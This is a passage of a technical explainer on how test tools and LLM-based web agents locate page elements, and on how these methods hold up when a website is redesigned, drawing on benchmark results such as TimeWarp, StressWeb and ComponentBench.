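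The 98.8% is probably too favourable because it comes from the same data that the researchers used for tuning. Tuning on one collection and testing on the other is stricter. This raised the score from 95.8% to 96.4% in one direction and from 79.6% to 83.1% in the other. In the first case, a tuned Similo without the hybrid's extra step did better, with 97.3%. Tuning still helped in these tests, but by less, and the two collections share many websites.

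Kluge and Stocco also estimate that a medium-sized organisation could cut its yearly repair bill from between $1.2 million and $8.6 million to well under $100,000. These sums are much too high, because Kluge and Stocco apply the share of locators that break in four months to every weekly release. They also assume that each broken locator takes up to three hours to repair, but in the Italian case study that figure comes from, it took three hours to repair all 25 tests.

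### Why 94% accuracy can be useless on a full page

The hybrid in the table includes VON Similo, a variant that Nass and colleagues developed after the original Similo. "VON" stands for "visually overlapping nodes", such as the container, icon and text that may make up a button and occupy nearly the same place on the screen. VON Similo combines the properties of such elements and compares the whole group with the recorded group. Clicking any member of the group usually works, but typing into a text box requires the right element, and VON Similo cannot distinguish it from the others. It found the exact element for 69.2% of the 510 broken locators, ten percentage points fewer than the original. The hybrid therefore uses VON Similo to select ten elements and Similo to choose among them.

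VON Similo had looked much better in its first evaluation, with an accuracy of 94.1%. In that evaluation, the method classified one pair of elements at a time, an old one and a new one, as matching or not. Half of the pairs matched, and the other half were random combinations.

The problem is harder on a real page, which Kluge and Stocco assume has about 800 elements, only one of them the target. The method recognised roughly 92% of the true matches and rejected 97% of the false ones, so it would wrongly accept about 24 of the other 799 elements (0.03 × 799). If the errors are independent, the chance of accepting only the target would be 0.97⁷⁹⁹ × 0.92, or about one in 40 billion. Rejecting 99.9% of the false matches would raise that chance to only about 41%.

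Choosing the element with the highest score tolerates more scoring errors, because a few wrong elements can score fairly high without being chosen, as long as the target scores higher. The target must still outscore the other 799 elements, so a result from isolated pairs is weak evidence of performance on a full page. The percentages in the table above come from full pages.

### GPT-4 picks from ten

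The "Home & Garden" error suggests using a language model for the step that depends on meaning. *Improving web element localization by using a large language model* (Nass, Alégroth and Feldt, 2023) describes such a method. VON Similo ranks the elements of the new page and passes the top ten to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The prompt lists the numbered candidates with their properties, along with the recorded properties of the target, and GPT-4 answers with the number of the most similar candidate. Including one worked example in the prompt improved the results slightly.

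The researchers tested this on 804 elements from the same 48 home pages. VON Similo alone found 734 of them (91.3%), and adding GPT-4 raised the total to 764 (95.0%). GPT-4 found 40 elements that VON Similo had missed, but missed ten that VON Similo had found. For 13 elements, the target was not among the top ten candidates, so GPT-4 could not choose it. A list of twenty would have included only five of those targets.

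The researchers collected GPT-4's explanations for the 70 elements that VON Similo had missed, and these contain reasoning that edit distance cannot supply. The model connected "Help" with "Support", and "Get premium" with "Upgrade to premium". It also linked "Log in" with "Sign up" because both concern accounts, although a user who wants one does not want the other. When the recorded element was called "Store Locator" and no candidate had that text, GPT-4 chose "Account", explaining that this might relate to location. The prompt had asked for the most similar candidate and did not offer "none" as an answer.

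Each choice took about two seconds and cost 4.5 cents, compared with 29 milliseconds and no fee for VON Similo alone. These figures are from 2023, and newer models have long since surpassed the one tested.

Kluge and Stocco later reached 95.5% on practically the same elements with their tuned hybrid and no language model. The difference from GPT-4's score is three elements, and the comparison favours the hybrid because they had tuned it on this collection. They did not rerun GPT-4 because the original study had not specified the exact version and settings. Both percentages count a result as correct if it overlaps with the target; with exact matches, the hybrid's score falls to 92.8%. The result is best read as a tie between a 2023 model given one example and an algorithm adjusted to the test data. Better weights could therefore provide much of what GPT-4 contributed on these pages, though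 the comparison doesn't show how a current model would do with the tuned hybrid's list of ten.

### What a stored description cannot do

All the Similo results come from saved copies of home pages, which consist mostly of links, headings, images and menus. Tables and drop-down lists are more common deeper in a site, where a page may contain fifty rows with the same buttons and nearly the same neighbouring text. Kluge and Stocco also found that Similo often confused icons, which have no text to compare.

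The researchers chose only elements that they could find in both versions of a page, so the percentages exclude cases where a site's owner has removed the function, which may happen on a live site. Similo always returns an element, so in those cases it would select whichever remaining element had the highest score.

Similo also needs an earlier version of the same page on which someone has already identified the target. On an unfamiliar site, it cannot find the target from an instruction such as "open the account settings".

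Even with a record, Similo cannot handle the move from layout A to layout B. Once the menu is open, "Preferences" and "Sign out" are both buttons in nearly the same place, with the same neighbours, and neither has the old id or link address. Only the text is left to tell them apart, and on Similo's scale the similarity to "Settings" is about 0.41 for "Preferences" and 0.39 for "Sign out".

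## How does a language model match a step to an element?

Similo compares characters, so it could hardly distinguish "Preferences" from "Sign out". A language model can connect "Preferences" with the account settings by meaning, but it only accepts text or images and returns text. A program has to convert the page into a form the model can use, then convert the model's answer into a click or a highlight.

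The program usually works in a loop. It reads the page, leaves out elements that are invisible or do nothing, and numbers the rest. It sends the step and the numbered list to the model, which returns one of the numbers. The program clicks or highlights the element with that number, then reads the page again because the click may have changed it.

### From the page to a numbered list

The browser has already calculated the size, position and style of each element, so a program can easily remove the invisible ones. It is harder to tell which of the others a visitor can use. *STEWARD* (Tang and Shin, 2024) describes Steward, a web agent that does this with a fixed list of CSS selectors. Steward keeps a visible element if it has a tag such as `button`, `a` or `input`, a role such as "tab" or "checkbox", an `onclick` attribute (code that runs when someone clicks), or a class name that contains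 a word like "button" or "menu". On the website of Cabela's, an outdoor equipment shop, this reduced 4,564 elements to 371.

These rules rely on habits that most developers share. But a developer can make a plain container clickable by attaching a script to it, and that container may have none of the listed features. Steward would then drop it, and the model could not choose it.

The program then numbers the elements that remain. It can write these numbers into the page itself. *TimeWarp* (2026), a test of web agents on old website designs, does this with an extra attribute called `bid`. In one sample page, the link to the home page has `bid="7"` in the HTML and appears in the accessibility tree as `[7] link 'HomePage'`. A model can copy a short number more reliably than a long selector, and the program can easily check that the number is on the list.

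### PageGuide on layouts A and B

PageGuide's index holds a number, the text, the tag and the bounding box of each element. The bounding box is the smallest rectangle that encloses the element on the screen. For layout A, with invented positions, the index could look like this:

| Number | Text | Tag | Bounding box (left, top, width, height) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orders | `a` | 900, 20, 60, 24 |
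| 2 | Messages | `a` | 980, 20, 80, 24 |
| 3 | Settings | `a` | 1080, 20, 70, 24 |

The model receives the index together with the user's question, the number of the current step and a record of the previous steps. Nguyen and colleagues have it answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. For "open the account settings", a good answer would be:

```json
{
  "step": 1,
  "instruction": "Click 'Settings' in the top menu",
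  "highlight": { "index": 3, "text": "Settings" },
  "waitFor": "click",
  "isLastStep": true,
  "nextStepHint": "Your account settings will open"
}
```

The model's answer contains an instruction for the user, the number and text of the element to highlight, the action to take, and a hint about what happens next. The hint helps the user notice mistakes: if it says a settings page will open and none does, something has gone wrong. The element's text could serve as another check, since a program can reject an answer whose number and text belong to different elements.

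On layout B, the closed menu leaves only "Your profile" in the index, as number 1, assuming that the index takes the button's text from the picture's `alt` attribute. Nothing in the list mentions settings, but the prompt has a rule for this situation. If the target is probably hidden in a menu, the first step should be to open that menu. The prompt names some likely places, including "More" buttons, three-dot menus and settings icons. It also gives an example in which a user wants to report a video and the list contains "Share", "Save" and a button with three dots. The correct answer there is the three dots. On layout B, the model should therefore answer:

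```json
{
  "step": 1,
  "instruction": "Click your profile picture",
  "highlight": { "index": 1, "text": "Your profile" },
  "waitFor": "click",
  "isLastStep": false,
  "nextStepHint": "A menu with account options will open"
}
```

Once the user has opened the menu and confirmed the step, PageGuide builds a new index:

| Number | Text | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Your profile | `button` |
| 2 | Preferences | `button` |
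| 3 | Sign out | `button` |

The model should now return number 2 and mark the step as the last one.

The first answer is a guess, because the picture might lead to a public profile with no settings. If the page does not change as expected, PageGuide reads it again and generates the remaining steps from there. The answer format has no explicit option for "no element fits", which makes the model more likely to name an element even if the site lacks the function.

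Nguyen and colleagues tested this mode on Online-Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on live websites. With Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, it completed 61% of easy tasks, 27% of medium ones and 18% of hard ones. With the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 53%, 24% and 14%. Both tests used the same extension, so the improvement came from the model. These figures cover whole tasks, which can fail because of a bad plan even if every match is right.

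### From the number back to the element

A number on the list is valid only until the page changes. If a "Help" button appears above "Preferences" in the open menu, "Preferences" becomes number 3. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models handle situations that change while they work, therefore limits each number to the observation in which it appears. The web agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) also gets new element references when the page's state changes. A program that reused a number the next day would have the same problem as a script with an absolute path.

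To act on the model's answer, the program has to find the live element that the number refers to. If it has written the numbers into the page, it can use an ordinary CSS selector such as `[bid="7"]`. A semantic match can therefore end with a selector, but the program created that selector moments earlier and will not need it again. Steward then uses Playwright to perform the action, so the model's "click" becomes a call to Playwright's click function.

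### How a short list can lose the target

Most of a page is irrelevant to any one task. *Region4Web* (2026) reports thousands of DOM nodes per page, but a median of six actions on a page during a task. A shorter list of elements costs less and gives the model fewer chances to choose the wrong one. Steward therefore shortens its list of 371 elements further.

Steward first sends a screenshot to a vision model, which suggests the next action, e.g. clicking the "Camping" category. A language model turns this suggestion into search words, such as "camping", "outdoors" and "menu", and Steward keeps only elements that contain one of them. On the Cabela's site, this left 29 elements. Steward also uses a password-strength estimator to remove attribute values that look random, because a value that would make a strong password is probably a generated code with no meaning for the model.

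The final choice has two stages. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was cheap at the time, proposes the 15 most suitable elements, and the more capable GPT-4 Turbo chooses one of them along with an action. If the target is missing from the shortened list, the second model cannot recover it, so the overall accuracy is

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{target in list}) \times P(\text{correct choice} \mid \text{target in list})$$

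Tang and Shin tested Steward on recorded tasks from Mind2Web. On one part of the test set, the filtered list contained the target in 62.0% of the steps, and Steward chose the right element and action in 46.6%. It was therefore right in about 75% of the steps where the target was in the list. Perfect choices from the list would have raised the overall result only to 62%. These figures are somewhat too low, because the recordings count only one element as correct. For example, Steward was marked wrong for clicking "Hotels in New York City" instead of "Hotels" when the task was to find a hotel in New York.

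In a separate test, Tang and Shin ran Steward on live websites and judged the results by hand. Steward completed 12 of 30 tasks, and they attributed six of the 18 failures to the filter.

Like a plain text search, searching for words can also miss relevant elements that are labelled differently. If the search words were just "account" and "settings", the filter could remove "Preferences" before any model processed it.

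Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prune4Web*, propose a more forgiving filter. It keeps elements with interactive tags or roles and attaches nearby text to them, so a text box can receive the caption printed beside it. A language model then writes keywords for the step, each with a weight. A fixed program uses these to score every element:

$$\text{score} = \sum w \cdot \alpha \cdot \beta$$

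The sum covers every match between a keyword and a piece of the element's text. Here *w* is the keyword's weight, α is higher for an exact match than for a partial one, and β is higher for visible text than for an id or class name. The 20 highest-scoring elements go to the model that makes the final choice.

Suppose the model writes the keywords "settings" with a weight of 1 and "preferences" with a weight of 0.8, and α and β are both 1 for an exact match with visible text. The "Preferences" button then scores 0.8 and the "Sign out" button scores 0. Without the second keyword, the "Preferences" button would get no points for an exact match and could be filtered out on a page with hundreds of buttons. The model has to generate the synonym without access to the list of buttons.

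With this method, the system found the right element for 88.3% of single steps, up from 46.8%. The test supplied the correct description of each step, so planning mistakes did not count. GPT-4o wrote those descriptions for actions already recorded, and they may be more literal than what a user would type.

### The whole accessibility tree

Instead of filtering by keywords, a program can send the model the whole accessibility tree, which is much shorter than the HTML. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a field for a parcel's total weight takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the tree. The model can then choose the target even if it lacks a keyword, as long as it is in the tree.

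The tree can still be long. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of how quickly agents work in desktop programs, found that the tree can add thousands of tokens to each step. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes and providers charge for. Generating the tree also took considerably longer for programs with many elements, such as office software.

A shorter version of the list uses fewer tokens but can lose useful details. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) shows a long and a short version for the administration page of an online shop. The button "All Store Views" is marked `hasPopup: menu` in the long version, while the short one includes only the button and its name. On layout B, a similar detail would help the model guess that the "Your profile" button opens a menu.

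The longer list also contains a link with no name, `[10]: link ''`, which may be an icon that the developers did not label. A model that receives only the text can infer what this link does only from its neighbours, if at all. This is one reason many agents also send a screenshot.

### Numbered marks and coordinates

A program can also draw the numbers directly on the screenshot, usually with a box around each element, a technique called Set-of-Mark. The model can then use an element's appearance and position to choose a number that the program can look up. On layout B, the screenshot would show the user's picture in the corner with a "1" beside it. The marks can cover small text or crowd a busy page, and the program still has to find the elements in the DOM before marking them.

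The last option is to send only the screenshot and have the model answer with coordinates, such as "300, 40". *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents on computers and phones, uses screenshots alone for its main results because they are available everywhere, even when a program provides no clean description of its elements. Screenshots also show content that a DOM listing misses. Schiepanski and Piël (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, point out that browsers restrict access to the DOM of an embedded page from another site, and that a drawing area called a canvas can contain buttons that exist only as pixels.

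Coordinates require precision, though. *Realtime-Bench* shrinks a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels to an image of 768 by 432 before giving it to the model. The program has to multiply the model's answer by 2.5, so "300, 40" becomes a click at 750, 100. An icon 20 pixels wide on the screen is 8 pixels wide in the image. If the model aims 5 pixels in the image to the side of the icon's centre, the click lands 12.5 pixels off on the screen and misses the icon. A screenshot of the visible part of a page also leaves out everything further down, so the model may have to scroll to find the target.

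### The same tasks with different inputs

Until recently, general models could hardly use coordinates. Schiepanski and Piël gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, 52 page states from real websites and asked which elements to use next. It answered correctly for 67% of the states with numbered marks and a text list, 62% with the text list alone, and 2% with a plain screenshot. The difference between 67% and 62% could easily be due to chance. The model received the whole-page screenshots at a reduced size, so small buttons would have been especially hard to hit.

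Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, provide a larger and more recent comparison. They built 2,910 short tasks on web pages, each focused on one kind of control, such as a menu, a date picker or a table with filters. A person needed 2.7 actions per task on average. The models had up to 20 steps and worked with three kinds of input in otherwise identical conditions:

| Model | Accessibility tree and screenshot | Screenshot with numbered marks | Screenshot alone, coordinates |
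|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% |

The tree worked better than numbered marks for all six models. Coordinates were the best input for GPT-5.4 but by far the worst for GPT-5 mini, so the best input depends on the model.

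Page layout also affects success, more so with coordinates than with the tree. Moderate clutter lowered average success by 14.3 percentage points with coordinates but by only 0.2 with the tree. Tight spacing lowered it by 13.6 points with coordinates and 4.5 with the tree. GPT-5.4 did better with coordinates on pages without clutter (86.1% against 81.6%) and better with the tree on moderately cluttered ones (82.3% against 72.6%). When buttons are closer together, a small error in a coordinate is more likely to put the click on a neighbouring button, but a list of names and roles is no harder to read.

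Success also depended on the type of control. For menus and other navigation controls, which are closest to the "account settings" example, average success was 96.1% with the tree, 89.9% with marks and 83.1% with coordinates. For drag and drop, it was 72.1%, 31.8% and 57.4%, respectively.

These percentages do not measure element accuracy, since a model can choose the right slider and still set it to the wrong value. Guan and colleagues sorted 8,864 failures by cause and attributed only 11.2% to a wrong target. Another 19.9% happened because a menu, selection or editing mode closed before the model had finished with it. But the causes are hard to separate. When a language model sorted the failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite under a different scheme, it attributed 31.6% to a wrong target.

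The results may also favour the accessibility tree. Almost all the pages use one of three popular libraries of ready-made controls, which probably have better roles and labels than those on the average website.

A second comparison changes only the form of the answer. Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MAG*, had models complete tasks on copies of websites and write an instruction for a human user at every step, much as PageGuide does. The models always received a screenshot with numbered marks and a text list, but had to answer with a number in one version and with coordinates in the other. GPT-5.5 completed 35.6% of the 174 tasks with numbers and 37.4% with coordinates, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 27.6% and 27.0%. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash showed a clear difference, with 34.5% for numbers and 20.7% for coordinates.

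Gan and colleagues also found a weakness in the marks. To prepare their data, they looked up which marked element each click, text entry or selection had hit in recordings of successful tasks. In 1,019 of 4,768 cases (21.4%), they found no marked element at the action's position. Some of these actions may have been unnecessary, but others probably hit working controls that the program had failed to mark, so a model that can answer only with a number could not have repeated them.

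The lookup also sometimes returned the wrong element when an open menu lay on top of others. An automatic check flagged 3.9% of the marked click targets as doubtful, mostly in such menus. The lookup could make the same mistake with "Preferences" on layout B if its menu opened over other buttons.

Some newer systems therefore allow both kinds of answer. The agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* can click an element by its reference or a point by its coordinates. In *Realtime-Bench*, models can use coordinates when no mark fits.

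### What is semantic, and what still depends on the DOM

Semantic matching happens when the model chooses an element. The model processes the step and the list as one text and calculates which answer is most likely to follow. It has learned from training on large amounts of text that websites use "settings" and "preferences" for much the same thing, so number 2 is a more likely answer than number 3 on layout B.

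The model can also use the text around an element. *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models* (Gur, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) describes a login form where the box for an email address serves as the username field, as one can tell from the password box next to it. The researchers trained models to sort elements from shopping sites into 66 categories. Models that had already learned from ordinary text were 12% more accurate than models trained only on the labelled web pages, so general knowledge of language helped with web pages.

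A model needs nearby text to tell apart elements that have the same name. One task in *ComponentBench* has three small tables called "Orders", "Invoices" and "Payouts". The model must set two filters for the invoices and then press the "Apply" button that belongs to that table, which it can identify from the table's heading.

A model can match icons in a similar way if it receives them in some form. In PageGuide's example, the three dots are a text character in the index, and the model can recognise them as a common sign for a menu. A gear that exists only as a picture has to appear in a screenshot or have a label in the code. PageGuide's guide prompt lists no screenshot among its inputs, so the model depends on the label.

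The rest of the process is symbolic. The program uses tags, roles and attributes to decide which elements to list, then uses the DOM again to find the element that matches the model's number. If the model returns coordinates instead, the program doesn't need a list, but the browser still determines which element is at that point and receives the click. A tool that highlights elements for a user also has to attach the highlight to something on the page.

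Steward depends on the DOM less than a fixed selector does, because its filter requires only that a button have one of the features buttons usually have. A site's owner can rename every id and reorder every menu without affecting the filter.

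## Does matching survive a redesign of the same site?

A redesign can change how a page looks, how its code is written, and the steps a user takes to reach a function. Most redesigns change all three at once, but each kind of change affects semantic matching differently.

| Kind of change | Example on layout A | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | "Settings" becomes a large green box at the right edge of the screen | choose the same element again |
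| Code | the id changes and the link becomes a button | choose the same element, now listed as a button |
| Workflow | "Settings" moves behind the user's picture | open the menu, read the page again, then choose |

A site's owner can change its appearance through style rules alone, which leaves the DOM unchanged. None of the three locators for layout A would break, and a model that works from a text list would receive the same list. Only a model that works from a screenshot would receive different input, so selectors have an advantage here.

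If only the code changes, the screenshot stays the same, but the text list may show elements with new roles or in a different order. The page still contains an element called "Settings", which is as easy to match as before unless the new code drops the label or the program's filter no longer classifies the element as clickable.

A change in workflow is harder because the model may first have to click an element that doesn't mention settings, as on layout B. The model needs a new plan, and it can fail without making a wrong match, e.g. by giving up when nothing on the list seems to fit. The wording of the step also matters. "Open the account settings" lets the model choose a route, instead of prescribing the old one as "Click 'Settings' in the top menu" does.

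### A single step on a restyled page

Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, measured how a page's appearance affects a model's choice of a single element. They took 390 steps from saved Mind2Web pages and made three altered copies of each page. One copy had a new visual style and a new order of buttons, one had smaller text, and one showed the page at 70% zoom. They checked by hand that the target was still recognisable and that the instruction fitted only one element. The models received a screenshot and had to answer with a position on it.

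The table shows the results for instructions that name the target, such as "Click on 'Submit' button". The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Original page | New style and order | Smaller text | 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | 92.8% | −1.3 | −0.4 | −3.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0% | −2.4 | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9% | −2.8 | −0.1 | −3.3 |

All three are small models with seven billion parameters and the same base. On average they handled the new style well, but it changed the outcome of 9% to 11% of the steps, some for the better and some for the worse. These figures imply that roughly 6% to 8% of the steps that a model got right on the original page went wrong on the restyled one.

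That matters to anyone who has tested a routine on the old design. As with long scripts, the risk grows with each step, so at 7% per step, a ten-step routine would still run to the end only about 48% of the time. Some of the changed outcomes may have been random, since a model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

Accuracy was much lower for instructions that describe a position, such as "click on the button above 'Email'". On the original pages, GTA1 got 66% of these right, Qwen2.5-VL 45% and UI-TARS-1.5 35%. A redesign can also make such an instruction false by moving the button, so a step that names the button's function is safer.

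### Six versions of three websites

*TimeWarp* tests whole tasks on three purpose-built sites, an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces. Five recreate designs from different periods between about 2000 and 2025, modelled on Wikipedia, BBC News and online shops such as Amazon. The sixth is a simple interface that doesn't represent any period. The articles and products are the same in every version, and each of the 231 goals is repeated across all six, which makes 1,386 tasks. One goal is to find out how many sound bars the shop sells for less than $150.

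The versions differ in appearance, code and workflow. The average shop page has between 4 and 35 interactive elements, depending on the version. The oldest version of the encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page and offers no suggestions, so a visitor has to type an article's exact title. The fifth version of the news site hides its search box until the visitor clicks an icon, and the fifth version of the shop shows pop-up advertisements. *TimeWarp* therefore measures the effect of a complete redesign and cannot isolate the effect of one kind of change.

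People had a 97.1% success rate on every version. They first tried each goal on one randomly chosen version, then repeated the failed and more difficult goals on all six. The second attempt probably raised their success rate, but they could clearly use the old designs.

The models did far worse. The table shows the percentage of goals that two of them achieved on each version without any special training:

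| Model and input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, screenshot with numbered marks | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, plain screenshot | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B, accessibility tree | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
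| Gemma-3 12B, screenshot with numbered marks | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B, plain screenshot | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 8.1 |

For Qwen-3 VL 8B, the gap between the best and worst versions of a site is 7.4 points with HTML, 8.1 with the accessibility tree and 18.8 with numbered marks on screenshots. The model and goals are the same, so the larger gap must come from the input. The researchers conclude that agents using screenshots are vulnerable to changes in a website, and suggest this is because a site's appearance changes more than its code.

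The evidence for this is strongest for screenshots with marks. With plain screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B achieved almost none of the goals on any version, so its small gap means little. Gemma-3 12B varied less with plain screenshots (2.6 points) than with the accessibility tree (6.5), but it achieved only about half as many goals. The test also suits text-based agents, because 172 of the 231 goals require no visual information.

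Some of the failures with screenshots may have had little to do with recognising an element. On the oldest encyclopedia, several models kept clicking on things that weren't clickable and never found the search box, perhaps because they didn't scroll down to it.

The differences between versions are less clear for text input. The researchers set aside 128 goals for training and tested on the remaining 103, few enough that a gap of several points can arise by chance. They also counted the goals that an agent achieved on at least one version but missed on at least one other, and they attribute such failures to the version. For Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, the share was 75%. But an agent with an independent 20% chance of success on every attempt, which is close to this model's average, would have a share of about 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, even if all six versions were equally difficult, so the measure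 can't separate the effect of a redesign from luck.

### Training on one version or on several

Developers often fine-tune a model for web tasks, which means training a finished model further on examples of the work. In *TimeWarp*, the examples came from GPT-5, an OpenAI model that completed the training tasks while the researchers recorded its steps. They then trained Qwen-3 4B on recordings from different versions and tested it on all six:

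| Versions used in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on only the oldest version raised the success rate by one point on that version but lowered it by nine points on the fifth, to about half that of the untrained model. The drop was larger for versions whose designs differed more from the oldest. The model had probably learned patterns specific to one interface, such as where to look for the search box. A fine-tuned model can therefore become tied to a layout much as a script does, even though it still reads the page before each step.

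The model trained on five versions scored 29.7% on the unseen sixth version, compared with 23.0% without training. The variety of versions is only part of the reason, because this model also learned from about five times as many examples as the models trained on one version. Even on version 1, it did better than the model trained only on that version, whose sole disadvantage there was having fewer examples.

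Training on all six versions raised the average success rate of Qwen-3 4B from 20.4% to 37.7% and that of Llama-3.1 8B from 0.7% to 27.0%. In this training, the models learned to imitate GPT-5's reasoning, plans and notes as well as its actions. When they imitated only the actions, again on all six versions, Qwen-3 4B reached 18.5% and Llama-3.1 8B reached 0.3%, so recordings from several designs were of little use without the reasoning behind them. Llama-3.1 8B could hardly complete any task before the training, so most of its gain came from learning to operate a website at all. A variant of Qwen-3 4B that already reasons at length before it answers fell from 28.8% to 27.4%.

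A click recorded on one version of a site is useless on another, so to collect the recordings, the researchers had people refine a written plan for each goal while using only one version. A plan consisted of steps such as typing "Biology" into the search box and checking the list of related pages. GPT-5 then followed the same plans on all six versions and completed 757 of the 768 training tasks (98.6%). In a smaller trial with unrefined plans, it completed 60% to 70%.

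This suggests that a good plan in words can keep working after several redesigns. But the 98.6% overstates how well GPT-5 handled the pages, because the researchers also gave it the correct answer to each task, and the automatic check covered only the final answer.

### When a click has to become a double click

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, generated ten working websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Agents attempted each task on the normal site and under six other conditions, each with one deliberate disturbance. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field, so an agent gets credit for part of a task.

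| Condition | What changes | Average score of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | nothing | about 54% |
| Altered code | split text, decoy elements, changed attributes | 49.8% |
| Failing actions | clicks and text entries fail 35% of the time | 46.1% |
| Shifted layout | text size, rotation and position | 45.8% |
| Pop-ups | windows interrupt the task | 43.0% |
| Double click, announced | some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31.3% |
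| Double click, unannounced | the same, without an explanation | 26.2% |

The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, o4-mini, GLM-4.6V, Qwen3-VL-235B and three versions of Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). They scored only 43.0% to 61.4% even on the clean sites. Computer science students who did the same tasks scored 100% in all seven conditions and needed about seven steps per task on the clean sites. The models took between 49 and 80 steps on average, with a limit of 100.

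The models already missed about 46% of the checkpoints on unchanged sites. Altering the code lowered scores by about 4 points, and shifting the layout lowered them by about 8. Requiring a double click without notice lowered them by about 28 points, although the buttons looked the same and kept their labels. A single click now only selected the button, and an agent had to work out from this that one click was no longer enough.

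Most agents didn't work out that they needed to double-click. Bai and colleagues found that agents immediately repeated exactly the same action in 58% of runs on the clean sites and 96% of runs on sites that required an unannounced double click. One agent repeated an action 92 times in a row. An agent that keeps clicking the same button has often found the right element but is using it the wrong way.

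The loss from altered code is harder to interpret because the agents had to write selectors. They received the HTML and screenshots, but were instructed to name an element with a selector such as `button:has-text("Text")`, and to use coordinates only if selectors kept failing. An agent could identify the right button and still write a selector that failed on the altered code. If the agents had chosen from a numbered list of elements, the program would have located the chosen element for them.

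### Upgrades of real software

The disturbances in *StressWeb* are artificial, and a real upgrade may make a site easier to use. In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) moved 180 tasks on GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, from version 15 to versions 16 and 18.9. The upgrades changed the DOM, the selectors and the order of some pages. The researchers tested three agents that store what they learn from earlier tasks. Each agent attempted the tasks on the new version twice, once starting with no memory and once with its memory from version 15.

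| Agent | Tasks completed on 18.9, starting fresh | With memory from version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 88 | 62 |
| ReasoningBank | 90 | 70 |
| SKILL.nb | 110 | 111 |

When they started without saved memory, all three agents did better on the newer versions than on version 15. The researchers suggest that the newer pages offer more stable locators and may be closer to what the models saw in training. Old memory hurt the performance of two agents because it contained details of the old interface, such as element identifiers and procedures that depended on the page layout. The third agent, SKILL.nb, did not lose performance because it keeps a description of each step in words and returns to it when the stored code no longer works.

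*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) reports a less favourable result for new versions. Its 355 tasks cover GitLab, the shop software Magento and the publishing system WordPress. Four methods learned reusable procedures on one version of each site, then attempted the same tasks on another version or visual theme. Average success fell from 46% on the original version to 36% on the other. Changes to the original version's layout and code lowered success only to 41%, while windows that blocked the page lowered it to 22%.

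Outdated procedures probably explain only part of the fall from 46% to 36%. Two of the methods used a stored procedure less than once in every five tasks, yet their success rates also fell, by about 12 and 6 points. The other versions may have been harder for the models to use. Whether an upgrade helps or hurts an agent seems to depend on the site and the two versions compared.

An agent with a memory also has to notice which of its stored guidance is out of date. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) reports a test in which four trained models judged whether stored guidance still applied after a real version change. The test used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the cases in a category and is usually right when it assigns that category. The average was 91% for guidance the agent should follow, 64% for guidance it should ignore and 59% for guidance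 that was partly valid. Partly valid guidance is probably common after a redesign, because a site's owner may move one function and leave the rest in place.

### How much of the loss is due to matching?

None of these whole-task tests reports how often the agent chose the right element at each step, so the share of the loss due to matching can only be estimated. It is probably small for the unannounced double click in *StressWeb*, where the buttons stayed recognisable. The same applies to failing actions, and largely to pop-ups, although the agent has to find the button that closes them.

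Matching could account for much more of the decline when a page's appearance changes. The shifted layout in *StressWeb* lowered the average score by about 15% of its original value. In a seven-step task, a loss of 2.3% at each step would have the same effect, since 0.977⁷ is about 0.85. Wang and colleagues measured losses of about that size when they restyled pages. The calculation is rough, because the two tests used different models, agents can recover from a wrong click, and the checkpoints don't correspond exactly to steps. But it shows that a small decline in element accuracy can explain a noticeable decline in task success.

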